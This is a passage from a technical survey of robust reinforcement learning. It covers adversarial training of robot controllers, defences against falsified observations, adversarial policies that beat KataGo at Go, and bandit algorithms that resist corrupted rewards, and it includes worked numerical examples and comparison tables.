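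One remedy is to tune the limit on the adversary until the protagonist can still match its undisturbed performance, as in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019). But whatever the limit, a zero-sum adversary almost always does best by pushing as hard as it can, according to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019). That paper therefore adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward, so that the adversary is rewarded for weak pushes while the protagonist is still learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) introduced QARL, which starts with a nearly random adversary and gradually makes it more rational, because the protagonist would end up less robust if the adversary stayed random.

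Alternating updates can also fail when a stable solution exists. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear systems, including one with a single number $x$ that the protagonist should keep near zero. The protagonist's action is $-Kx$ and the adversary's is $-Lx$, so that

$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,x_t$$

The system is stable if the bracket is between $-1$ and $1$. With $K=-4.6$ and no adversary it is 0.63, so $x$ shrinks by over a third per step. If $K$ then stays fixed while the adversary improves, $L$ keeps rising, and once it passes about 2.5, the bracket exceeds 1 and $x$ grows without limit. Training never reaches the solution of the game, $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$, where the bracket is 0.36.

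Starting from $K=-6.6$ avoids this failure, and the adversary settles at $L=-2.56$. The next round of updates can still destabilise the system, because the protagonist's cost includes a credit for the adversary's effort. The fixed adversary exerts more effort when $x$ is larger, so the protagonist can lower its cost by letting $x$ grow. Zhang and colleagues proved that training converges if the protagonist starts from a controller that is stable even against the worst adversary, and makes only one small update each time the adversary has found its best response. The proof covers linear dynamics, but updating the protagonist slowly is easy to try with neural networks.

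Zouitine and colleagues also mention the risk that gradient updates stop at a pair of policies that does not solve the game. For instance, a walker that has learned to lean against pushes from the left may still fall when pushed from the right. Training against a population of adversaries makes this less likely.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, studied what goes wrong when SAC is the base learner. In a walking task, a standard adversary kept the robot low, tilted and nearly motionless for much of training. The adversary also made SAC's two critics disagree. SAC uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overrating actions, so large disagreements make it underrate them.

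Wu and colleagues' method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward to $-(r+R(s))$, where $r$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ rises as the robot gets closer to falling. The adversary then gains less from pushing a robot that is already unstable. RACER also penalises the squared difference between the critics. They tested each protagonist against a new adversary trained to defeat it. On the walking task, RACER scored 300, QARL 254 and RARL 258, with standard deviations near 50 over five runs. RACER also had the highest average on the other three tasks, but on the hopper its standard deviation was as large as its score. The results are promising but not conclusive, and all come from simulation.

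### One cautious policy or one that adapts

A policy without memory must act the same way in conditions that look the same to it. If the delivery robot cannot see whether the ramp is wet, its cautious choice is the corridor, which earns 9.0 points per delivery in either condition. With memory, a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day could try the ramp for the first few and count the failures. On dry days it would keep using the ramp and earn about 9.8 points per delivery. On wet days it would lose a little on the first few deliveries and then switch to the corridor.

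Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy can adapt in this way because its memory summarises past states and actions. During training, only the critic received the true parameters. When the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the real puck, which changed its friction, the policy succeeded in 91% of trials, about as often as without the packet.

Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, splits training into two stages. First, a policy trains in simulation with a compact code for the simulator's true parameters as an extra input. A second network then learns to estimate this code from recent states and actions, because the true parameters are not available on the real robot.

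An adaptive policy is the better choice when a condition lasts long enough to identify and early mistakes do little harm, but a cautious policy is safer when conditions change suddenly or the first mistake could break the robot. An adaptive policy may also misidentify conditions outside its training range. The builder can test for this by changing the friction in the middle of an episode and measuring how long the return takes to recover.

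### Keeping a real robot within a safety limit

Many robots must also keep some quantity, such as the number of collisions, within a limit. Domain randomisation can apply the limit to the average over all simulator draws, but the real robot may exceed this average. For example, if a policy causes 2 collisions on each floor in half of the simulations and 8 on each slippery floor in the other half, it meets a limit of 5 on average but exceeds it on every slippery floor.

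As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, showed that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulator and reality. That term contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma=0.99$, so even a small mismatch may matter. Nobody can measure the mismatch without data from the real robot. SPiDR estimates it by running each action in $n$ simulators with different parameters and comparing the predicted next states. It then adds their disagreement to the cost:

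$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state in simulator $i$. If three simulators predict positions of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, the penalty with $\lambda=10$ is about 0.003. If they predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it is 0.6. The policy therefore learns to avoid actions whose outcome depends strongly on the unknown parameters. Everything else in the training stays the same, and in the researchers' tests eight simulators were enough to stay within the limit, with little extra running time.

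As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, with ten. Domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR met it in simulation and on hardware. SPiDR also did better at the car's task, because the domain-randomised policy drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The researchers used RAMU's default settings, so tuning might have helped.

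SPiDR's guarantee of staying within the limit holds only if $\lambda$ times the disagreement is at least as large as the true effect of the mismatch. If all the simulators leave out the same thing, such as play in a worn joint, they may agree and still be wrong. In one simulated test, the race car was subject to effects missing from its training simulator, and SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit. This is encouraging, but the first trials on a new robot still need someone ready to stop it.

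### Choosing a method

Domain randomisation is usually the first method to try, because it adds little overhead and leaves the base learner unchanged. If the return is good on average but poor at the edges of the randomised ranges, EPOpt or M2TD3 is the next option. Training against an adversary takes more tuning, but is worthwhile when the main danger is unexpected pushes or when the builder cannot list what may change.

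| Method | What it needs | What it protects against | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Adjustable simulator, list of parameters and ranges | Typical changes within the ranges | Good average, poor return at the edges; large gap between simulation and reality |
| EPOpt | The same, with many more episodes | The worst fraction of the ranges | Noisy training; low return in ordinary conditions |
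| M2TD3 | Parameters that the critic can take as input | The worst parameters within the ranges | A plain search over the ranges finds worse parameters than the adversary did |
| RARL | Simulator that accepts outside forces, a force limit | Pushes, and changes that act like forces | Return stays near zero, or swings as the two policies alternate |
| Action-robust training | Control over the executed command | Weak or inaccurate motors | Good return under altered commands, poor return under outside forces |
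| Policy that adapts | Memory, and conditions that last | Lasting changes that recent history reveals | Slow recovery after a sudden change |
| SPiDR | Several simulators, a cost and a limit | Breaking the safety limit on the real robot | Real cost above the limit, or a policy that hardly moves |

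## Defending against false observations and hostile opponents

Changing a simulator's friction or pushing the robot alters how the world responds to the policy's actions. A policy can also fail in an unchanged world if sensor error or tampering makes its observations false. In a game, it may still lose when its observations are accurate and every move is legal, because an opponent steers play into positions that were absent from its training.

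### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process to describe false readings. An observation adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one from a set $B(s)$, which usually contains only states close to $s$. The policy acts on the false state, but the reward and the next state depend on the true one. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

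$$\tilde V^\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

In the robust Bellman equation, nature picks the transition probabilities, whereas here $P$ stays nominal and the adversary picks the input to the policy. A robot that slides back down a wet ramp can see that it is at the depot again and choose another route, but a robot with a false position reading may turn into a wall, and the next reading may not reveal the mistake.

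A robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set has one deterministic policy that is best from every state, but this no longer holds when observations can be false. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in each of which one of two actions earns a point and the other earns nothing. Without an adversary, the best policy has a value of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. An adversary that can make any state look like any other can make this policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that picks actions at random keeps a value of 50 because it ignores the observations. Always taking the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, and no memoryless policy is best from all three.

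Memory can help because past readings and actions narrow down the policy's true position. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a grid world where an adversary could shift the reported position by one cell. These shifts repeatedly sent the best ordinary policy into a trap, but a policy with an eight-state memory earned nearly the full reward against the same adversary. However, the researchers computed this policy against a fixed adversary, so the result does not show that memory would defeat one that adapts in turn.

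### Penalising sensitivity to small errors

The random policy in the three-state example lost nothing because its action probabilities were the same in every state. Zhang and colleagues generalised this in their 2020 paper with a bound on the value an adversary can take away:

$$\max_s\big\{V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\big\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

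where $D_{TV}$ is total variation and $\alpha=2\big[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]$ times the largest absolute reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, but no policy can lose more than 100 in the first place. The bound is therefore informative only when the action probabilities differ by less than about 0.005. It motivates the defence but rarely gives a usable guarantee.

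The defence adds a penalty to the base learner's loss for changing the action when the reading changes slightly. For PPO with continuous actions, the policy draws each action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the penalty is

$$\mathcal R=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

If a motor command has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a false reading can move its mean from 0.1 to 0.5, the penalty for that state is 2. If the reading can move the mean only to 0.14, the penalty is 0.02. A weight $\kappa$ sets how much the penalty counts against reward. For DQN, which takes the action with the highest value, the penalty instead keeps that action ahead of the others by a margin.

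The inner maximum is awkward to compute because the gradient is zero at the true state, where an ordinary search would start. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search or use a convex relaxation, which gives an upper limit on how far the network's output can move.

The method, SA-PPO, worked well on a simulated humanoid. Plain PPO earned 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the worst of five attacks, while the better version of SA-PPO earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the worst one. On the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most one brightness step out of 255 lowered plain DQN's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. DQN with the penalty still scored 21.

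Too much smoothing makes the policy slow to react to real differences. On a simulated hopper, the return without an attack was 3,705 at the smoothing weight $\kappa$ the researchers chose, but only 1,436 at the largest weight they tried. $\kappa$ is too high when raising it lowers the return without an attack and no longer improves the return under attack.

### ATLA: training with a learned adversary

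For a fixed policy, finding the worst observation adversary is itself an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary sees the true state, its action is the false reading, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues built ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) on this in 2021:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the policy on the falsified readings, and update the policy with PPO.
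2. Hold the policy fixed, let the adversary add an error to each reading, clip the result to $B(s)$, and update the adversary with PPO.
3. Repeat, with one update each per round.

RARL similarly alternates between training the policy and training the adversary, but its adversary applies forces to the robot. ATLA's adversary changes only the readings the policy receives, which leaves the state partly hidden, so the researchers gave the policy a recurrent memory (an LSTM).

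They tested four simulated robots. The radius in the table is the largest error allowed in any one reading, after scaling the readings to comparable ranges. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the return under the most damaging of six kinds of attack.

| Robot (radius) | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
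| Walker (0.05) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| Half-cheetah (0.15) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Combining ATLA with the smoothness penalty gave the highest return under attack on all four robots. On the walker, its lead over ATLA alone is far too small to be meaningful, given standard deviations of about 1,000 between episodes. On the ant, which has 111 readings, ATLA did well only with the penalty. This fits the researchers' view that the two methods fix different weaknesses: the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small errors, and training against the adversary helps the policy learn to avoid situations where an error would do serious harm.

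Memory alone was not enough. PPO with an LSTM but no adversary fell to −886 on the half-cheetah, below plain PPO.

ATLA takes more work to train than plain PPO. The researchers trained it for 5 million steps on three of the robots, compared with 2 million for PPO, and it has a second set of learning rates to tune. To allow for chance, they trained 21 policies per method and reported the one with median robustness. They tested ATLA only against false readings, so its scores do not show how it would cope with a change in mass or friction.

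### How the attack decides the verdict

The same study shows how much a robustness score depends on the attack used. The next table varies only the attack, keeping the policies and radii fixed. The last column shows a hopper trained with an earlier defence, in which the policy trains against the critic attack.

| Attack | Ant, plain PPO | Hopper, plain PPO | Hopper, trained against the critic attack |
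|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 3,167 | 2,755 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 2,101 | 2,265 |
| Critic attack: lowers the training critic's estimate | 4,934 | 1,464 | 2,681 |
| Largest change in action | 1,759 | 1,410 | 1,395 |
| Robust Sarsa: lowers a value estimate fitted for the attack | 268 | 794 | 1,219 |
| Learned adversary | −872 | 636 | 291 |

Random noise reduces the ant's return by 7%, but the learned adversary makes it walk the wrong way, so testing with random noise alone would miss this failure.

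The hopper columns are more worrying for anyone comparing defences. The defended policy earns nearly twice as much as the undefended one under the critic attack, which it was trained to resist, so the defence looks like a clear success. Under the learned adversary, a stronger attack, it earns less than half as much as the undefended policy.

Even the learned adversary is not always the most damaging attack. Against ATLA with memory on the walker, Robust Sarsa brought the return down to 3,219 and the learned adversary only to 3,463. Each number came from a long search over 30 settings for Robust Sarsa and 100 to 200 trained adversaries per policy for the learned attack. A single adversary with default settings would probably have made the policies look safer. Every attack gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a stronger one may exist.

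### Guarantees from added noise

A certificate guarantees a minimum return under any attack within a stated size. The convex relaxation used for the smoothness penalty can certify single actions. For DQN with the penalty, it proved that no allowed change of pixels would alter any action in the Pong runs, which also guarantees the score. In the game RoadRunner, it could prove this for only 47.5% of actions. Zhang and colleagues thought in 2020 that certifying the reward was infeasible for most tasks.

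*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) obtained one by adding random noise to the observations on purpose. The smoothed policy draws normal noise $\delta_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every step and acts on $o_t+\delta_t$. If it reaches some total reward with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

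where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ limits the adversary's changes over the whole run, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The noise makes a true and a slightly false reading hard to tell apart, so the policy can't respond very differently to them. Repeating the calculation for every reward level gives a bound on the expected total reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also aims at a lower bound on the mean total reward, and covers attacks on actions as well as observations.

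If a robot delivers its parcel in 95% of noisy runs and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the formula guarantees a 74% success rate against an adversary with $B=0.2$ and 36% with $B=0.4$. These budgets are small compared with those in the ATLA tests, where the adversary could move each of the hopper's 11 readings by 0.075 at every step. Over 100 steps that comes to $B\approx2.5$, and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero. Raising $\sigma$ to 2.5 would restore the 74% guarantee only if the robot still succeeded in 95% of runs with noise strong enough to obscure its readings.

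The certificate also applies only to the noisy policy, which may earn less than the original, and only to the environment in which the builder ran it, so it doesn't hold if the ramp is wet. It covers averages over many runs, not any single run. Because $p$ comes from a finite number of runs, the builder has to use a cautious estimate of it.

### RoAd-RL: defences added after training

Some defences leave the policy unchanged and filter each observation before the policy receives it. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a software library for testing such filters and a benchmark of 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence. The policies came from DQN, PPO and SAC, each trained on both a lunar-landing task and a motorway-driving task. All three attacks use the policy's gradients. One changes all the readings in a single step, another changes them in ten smaller steps, and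 the third changes only the few most influential readings. Each combination ran for 600 episodes, divided among five attack sizes from 0 to 0.05.

The score is the area under the curve of return against attack size, divided by the same policy's area with no attack or defence, so 1 means no loss.

| Policy and attack | No defence | Average of the last three observations | Detector that replaces suspicious observations |
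|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, SAC, ten-step | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| Landing, DQN, single-step | 0.79 | 0.81 | −2.02 |
| Driving, DQN, ten-step | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Driving, SAC, ten-step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Averaging recovered part of the loss for SAC on the landing task. Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong, but their own results for SAC on the driving task contradict this. The attacks did no harm there, and averaging reduced the return by nearly half, probably because the average of three observations describes the situation one step ago. The detector's score for DQN on the landing task was almost the same under all three attacks, which suggests that the detector itself caused nearly all of the loss. Running every filter without an attack first would be an easy way to reveal this.

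Two sets of PPO scores need careful interpretation. On the landing task, PPO scored above 1 under attack, but it had barely learned the task, and small disturbances happened to help. On the driving task, it scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every defence, even with filters that ruined SAC's scores. A policy that almost ignored its observations would produce the same driving scores, so they are weak evidence of robustness.

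The library applies the defence after the attack, and the attacks use the gradients of the policy without the defence. An attacker who knew about the averaging could allow for it, so the scores for the filters that helped may be too high.

### Opponents who play by the rules

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the policy's environment, so a new opponent changes that environment without tampering with the sensors or breaking a rule. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how much this could harm KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

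The researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and it learned only from its own moves. After training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, the first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by luring it into passing too early. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo beat this adversary in all 1,000 test games.

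The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Even at 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human. KataGo's value estimates usually put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

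In December 2022, KataGo's developer added positions with such rings as starting points for a small share of training games, initially 0.08%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, another design for processing images, in case the weakness came from the network.

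| Program | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| The same | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New, without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
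| Nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs resisted the attacks they had trained on but lost to adversaries that trained against them afterwards. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human would handle as easily as the original, so KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes rather than the general idea. The defences made attacks harder, and the new adversary in the nine-round test nearly always lost once KataGo searched more. But that adversary had used less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it attacked.

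Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest faster ways to generate varied attacks. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning during an attack, since all these adversaries relied on a target that didn't change.

### Testing with an attacker who adapts

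The filters, the critic-trained hopper and KataGo all point to the same requirement for evaluation. An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or trains after the defence is final, with the defence in place. ATLA's adversary suits this purpose because it needs no gradients. It can treat the policy and any filter in front of it as one unit and learn from the returns alone. A reasonable test runs as follows:

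1. Measure the defended policy with no attack, to find what the defence costs.
2. Run random noise and several simple attacks.
3. Freeze the whole system and train new adversaries against it, from several starting points and with several settings.
4. Report the lowest return from any attack, along with the computation spent on finding it.

The starting points matter because an adversary can fail through poor training, even when its target is not robust. Three of the nine programs in Tseng and colleagues' training rounds looked fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them won few games. The adversary from the last round beat all three, even when they used a lot of search. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training. If a learned adversary does less damage than random noise, the tester should suspect that it was poorly trained before crediting the defence.

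## Learning online when some rewards are false

The policies in the last section had already stopped learning when the attack began. A policy that keeps learning while in use has a further weakness, because its choices determine what data it gets. If false rewards make a good action look bad, the learner rarely takes that action again and so collects few of the true rewards that would correct the mistake.

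### How a small attack defeats UCB

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is one of the most popular bandit algorithms. It plays every arm once and then, in each round $t$, plays the arm $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward observed from the arm and $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has played it. The second term, the bonus, is large for arms with few plays, so the learner keeps trying them until it has enough evidence.

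Suppose arm A pays 0.6 on average and arm B pays 0.5, over a million rounds. With honest rewards, UCB plays B about 2,500 times and its regret is about 250. Now suppose an adversary turns every reward from A to zero. UCB then plays A only when A's bonus alone exceeds B's average of about 0.5, which requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}>0.5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n<8\ln t$$

At a million rounds, $8\ln t$ is about 110, so UCB tries A only about 110 times. The adversary changes the reward by 0.6 on average each time, or about 66 in total. The learner plays B in nearly all the other rounds, and its regret is about 100,000.

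The adversary rarely has to act because the logarithm in UCB's bonus grows so slowly. Going from 100 plays of A to 110 takes about 670,000 rounds. If the attack stopped, UCB would usually recover, since an uncorrupted success raises A's average by more than it lowers A's bonus. But the adversary can easily keep the attack going.

Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proved that corruption on the order of $\log T$ is enough in general to make the learner play an attacker's target arm in almost every round, even if the attacker does not know the arms' mean rewards. Whenever the learner plays another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average a set margin below the target's. A similar attack works on $\varepsilon$-greedy, which plays the arm with the best average except for occasional random tries. Raising the target's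 rewards instead would require far more corruption, because the attacker would have to falsify the reward in almost every round.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to mislead UCB to about $\sqrt{\log T}$ and showed that it cannot go much lower. This attack relies on rewards having no fixed limits. In the version of UCB that both papers attack, with a noise level of 0.5, a single false reward of −6 on A's first play would stop the learner from choosing A again in the million rounds. A learner that rejects impossible values, such as a negative click count, would prevent this but remain vulnerable to the slower attack in the example.

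### Wider intervals and layers

Active arm elimination is closely related to UCB. It plays the remaining arms in turn, keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, and drops an arm when its interval lies entirely below another's. False rewards in the first few rounds can make it drop the best arm, and it cannot recover because it never plays a dropped arm again.

If the learner knows an upper limit on the corruption budget $C$, it can widen the intervals. False rewards totalling at most $C$ can shift an average over $n$ plays by at most $C/n$, so *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* gives each interval, with $K$ arms and a failure probability of $\delta$, the half-width

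$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KT/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{n}$$

This protection increases regret even if nobody attacks. With $C=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the learner has to play A and B about 240,000 times each before it can drop B, which adds about 24,000 in regret.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, who wrote that paper, also give an algorithm that does not need $C$. It runs about $\log_2 T$ copies of active arm elimination, called layers:

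1. In each round, draw layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and use layer 1 if the draw selects none.
2. Let that layer play whichever of its surviving arms it has played least, and record the reward in that layer only.
3. When a layer drops an arm, drop it from all the faster layers (those with lower numbers) as well.
4. If the chosen layer has no arms left, play an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

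The slow layers are hard to fool because they rarely see a false reward. With $C=66$, layer 7 runs in one round out of 128, so it receives about half a unit of corruption on average. The fast layers may be wrong until a slow one corrects them, and the wait grows in proportion to $C$. The regret bound therefore multiplies by $C$:

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

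up to a constant, where $a^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_a$ is the gap between its mean reward and that of arm $a$.

With the interval widths from the proof, layer 7 would need about 10,000 plays of each arm to drop B. Because layer 7 is used in only one round in 128, that would take about 2.6 million rounds, too late to correct the error in the million-round example. When slow layers drop arms that the fast layers favour, the builder should suspect that rewards were corrupted early in the run.

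### BARBAR

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, made the cost of corruption additive. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm permanently. It works in epochs that grow longer, and epoch $m$ runs as follows:

1. Plan $\lambda/\hat\Delta_a^2$ plays of each arm, where $\hat\Delta_a$ is the arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch (1 at the start) and $\lambda$ is a constant set by the required confidence.
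2. In each round, draw an arm at random in proportion to these planned numbers.
3. Estimate each arm's gap again from this epoch's rewards alone, but never set it below $2^{-m}$.

An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 still gets $4\lambda$ plays, so a good arm that looked bad has a chance to recover. To shift the averages noticeably, the adversary needs an amount of corruption proportional to the epoch's length, and the effect fades quickly over later epochs. With probability $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of the order

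$$KC+\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}\log\!\Big(\frac{K\log T}{\delta}\Big)$$

The factor $K$ arises when the adversary corrupts the rewards for a whole epoch so that all the arms look equally good. In the next epoch, BARBAR plays each arm as often as it would normally play the best one.

BARBAR's guarantee matters mainly in very long runs. For two arms and $\delta=0.01$, the proof uses a $\lambda$ of about 10,600. With a gap of 0.1, BARBAR plays A and B equally often for all million rounds and loses about 50,000 in reward, even with no corruption. A builder would need a much smaller $\lambda$ and would have to test it, because the proof does not cover it.

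*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) removes the factor $K$, leaving a bound of $C+\sum_a\log^2 T/\Delta_a$. It also covers several learners working together and learners that update only in batches, for which the corruption term grows with the length of the run. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends robust methods to cascading bandits, which model ranked lists such as search results.

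### Tsallis-INF

Adversarial bandit algorithms make no assumption about how the rewards arise, but most of them learn slowly when the rewards are well behaved. Tsallis-INF, from Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, achieves the best possible rates in both cases, up to constants, without knowing which case it faces. It works with losses, which here are 1 minus the reward:

1. Draw an arm from the current probabilities $w_a$.
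2. Divide the observed loss by $w_a$ and add the result to that arm's running total $\hat L_a$.
3. Set the new probabilities to

$$w_a=\frac{4}{\eta_t^2(\hat L_a-x)^2},\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{\sqrt t}$$

where $x$ is the number that makes them sum to 1.

The division in step 2 makes up for missing observations. If the learner draws an arm in one round out of ten, it counts each observed loss ten times, so the estimated total is right on average. In the example with honest rewards, the probability of playing B falls to about 0.001, or roughly $1/(\Delta^2t)$, after 100,000 rounds. This is low enough for logarithmic regret, but the learner still samples B and can notice if it improves.

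Whatever the rewards, Tsallis-INF's expected regret is at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$, or about 5,700 in the example. If the rewards are random apart from corruption of total size $C$, and one arm is clearly best, the regret is of the order

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}+\sqrt{C\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}}$$

With $C=66$ and an adversary that must act before the learner draws its arm, the paper's explicit constants limit the expected loss of true reward to about 1,000. UCB loses 100,000 to an adversary with the same budget. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightened the logarithms in this bound, which helps most when $C$ is large.

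Tsallis-INF also appears to lose little performance when no rewards are false. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations with average losses near 0.5, it clearly beat UCB and did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a standard method that plays each arm with the probability that it is the best. These results make Tsallis-INF the natural first choice when the adversary cannot see which arm the algorithm draws.

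For rare events such as clicks, a refinement uses the variance of the rewards. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) proposes an algorithm whose regret bound for two articles with click rates of 3% and 2% is about $15\ln T$ in long runs without corruption, compared with $156\ln T$ for the better of the two Tsallis-INF bounds. With corruption, the bound is of the order $\mathcal R+\sqrt{C\mathcal R}$, where $\mathcal R$ is the bound without corruption.

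### Which rewards count

The bounds above are hard to compare because they use different definitions of regret. BARBAR's bound concerns the true mean rewards, as in the definition from the first section. The layered algorithm's bound uses the altered rewards $\tilde r_t$ and compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight:

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\tilde r_t(a)-\tilde r_t(a_t)\big)$$

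Tsallis-INF's bound also uses altered rewards, but it bounds pseudo-regret, a weaker measure that compares the algorithm with the arm that does best on average over many runs. Gains in some runs can offset large losses in others, so a low pseudo-regret does not rule out a bad run.

| Method | Order of the bound, without logarithms | Rewards counted | Holds | Needs $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider intervals | $\sum_a(1+C)/\Delta_a$ | Altered | With high probability | Yes |
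| Layers | $\sum_a(1+KC)/\Delta_a$ | Altered | With high probability | No |
| BARBAR | $KC+\sum_a1/\Delta_a$ | True | With high probability | No |
| Tsallis-INF | $\sum_a1/\Delta_a+\sqrt{C\sum_a1/\Delta_a}$ | Altered | On average | No |

Ito (2021) points out in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* that pseudo-regret on true rewards and on altered rewards can differ by at most $2C$. In the UCB example that is 132, which is small next to 100,000, but with $C=10{,}000$ the difference can reach 20,000. The square root in Tsallis-INF's bound is then a poor guide to regret on the true rewards, for which the bound becomes linear in $C$ like the others.

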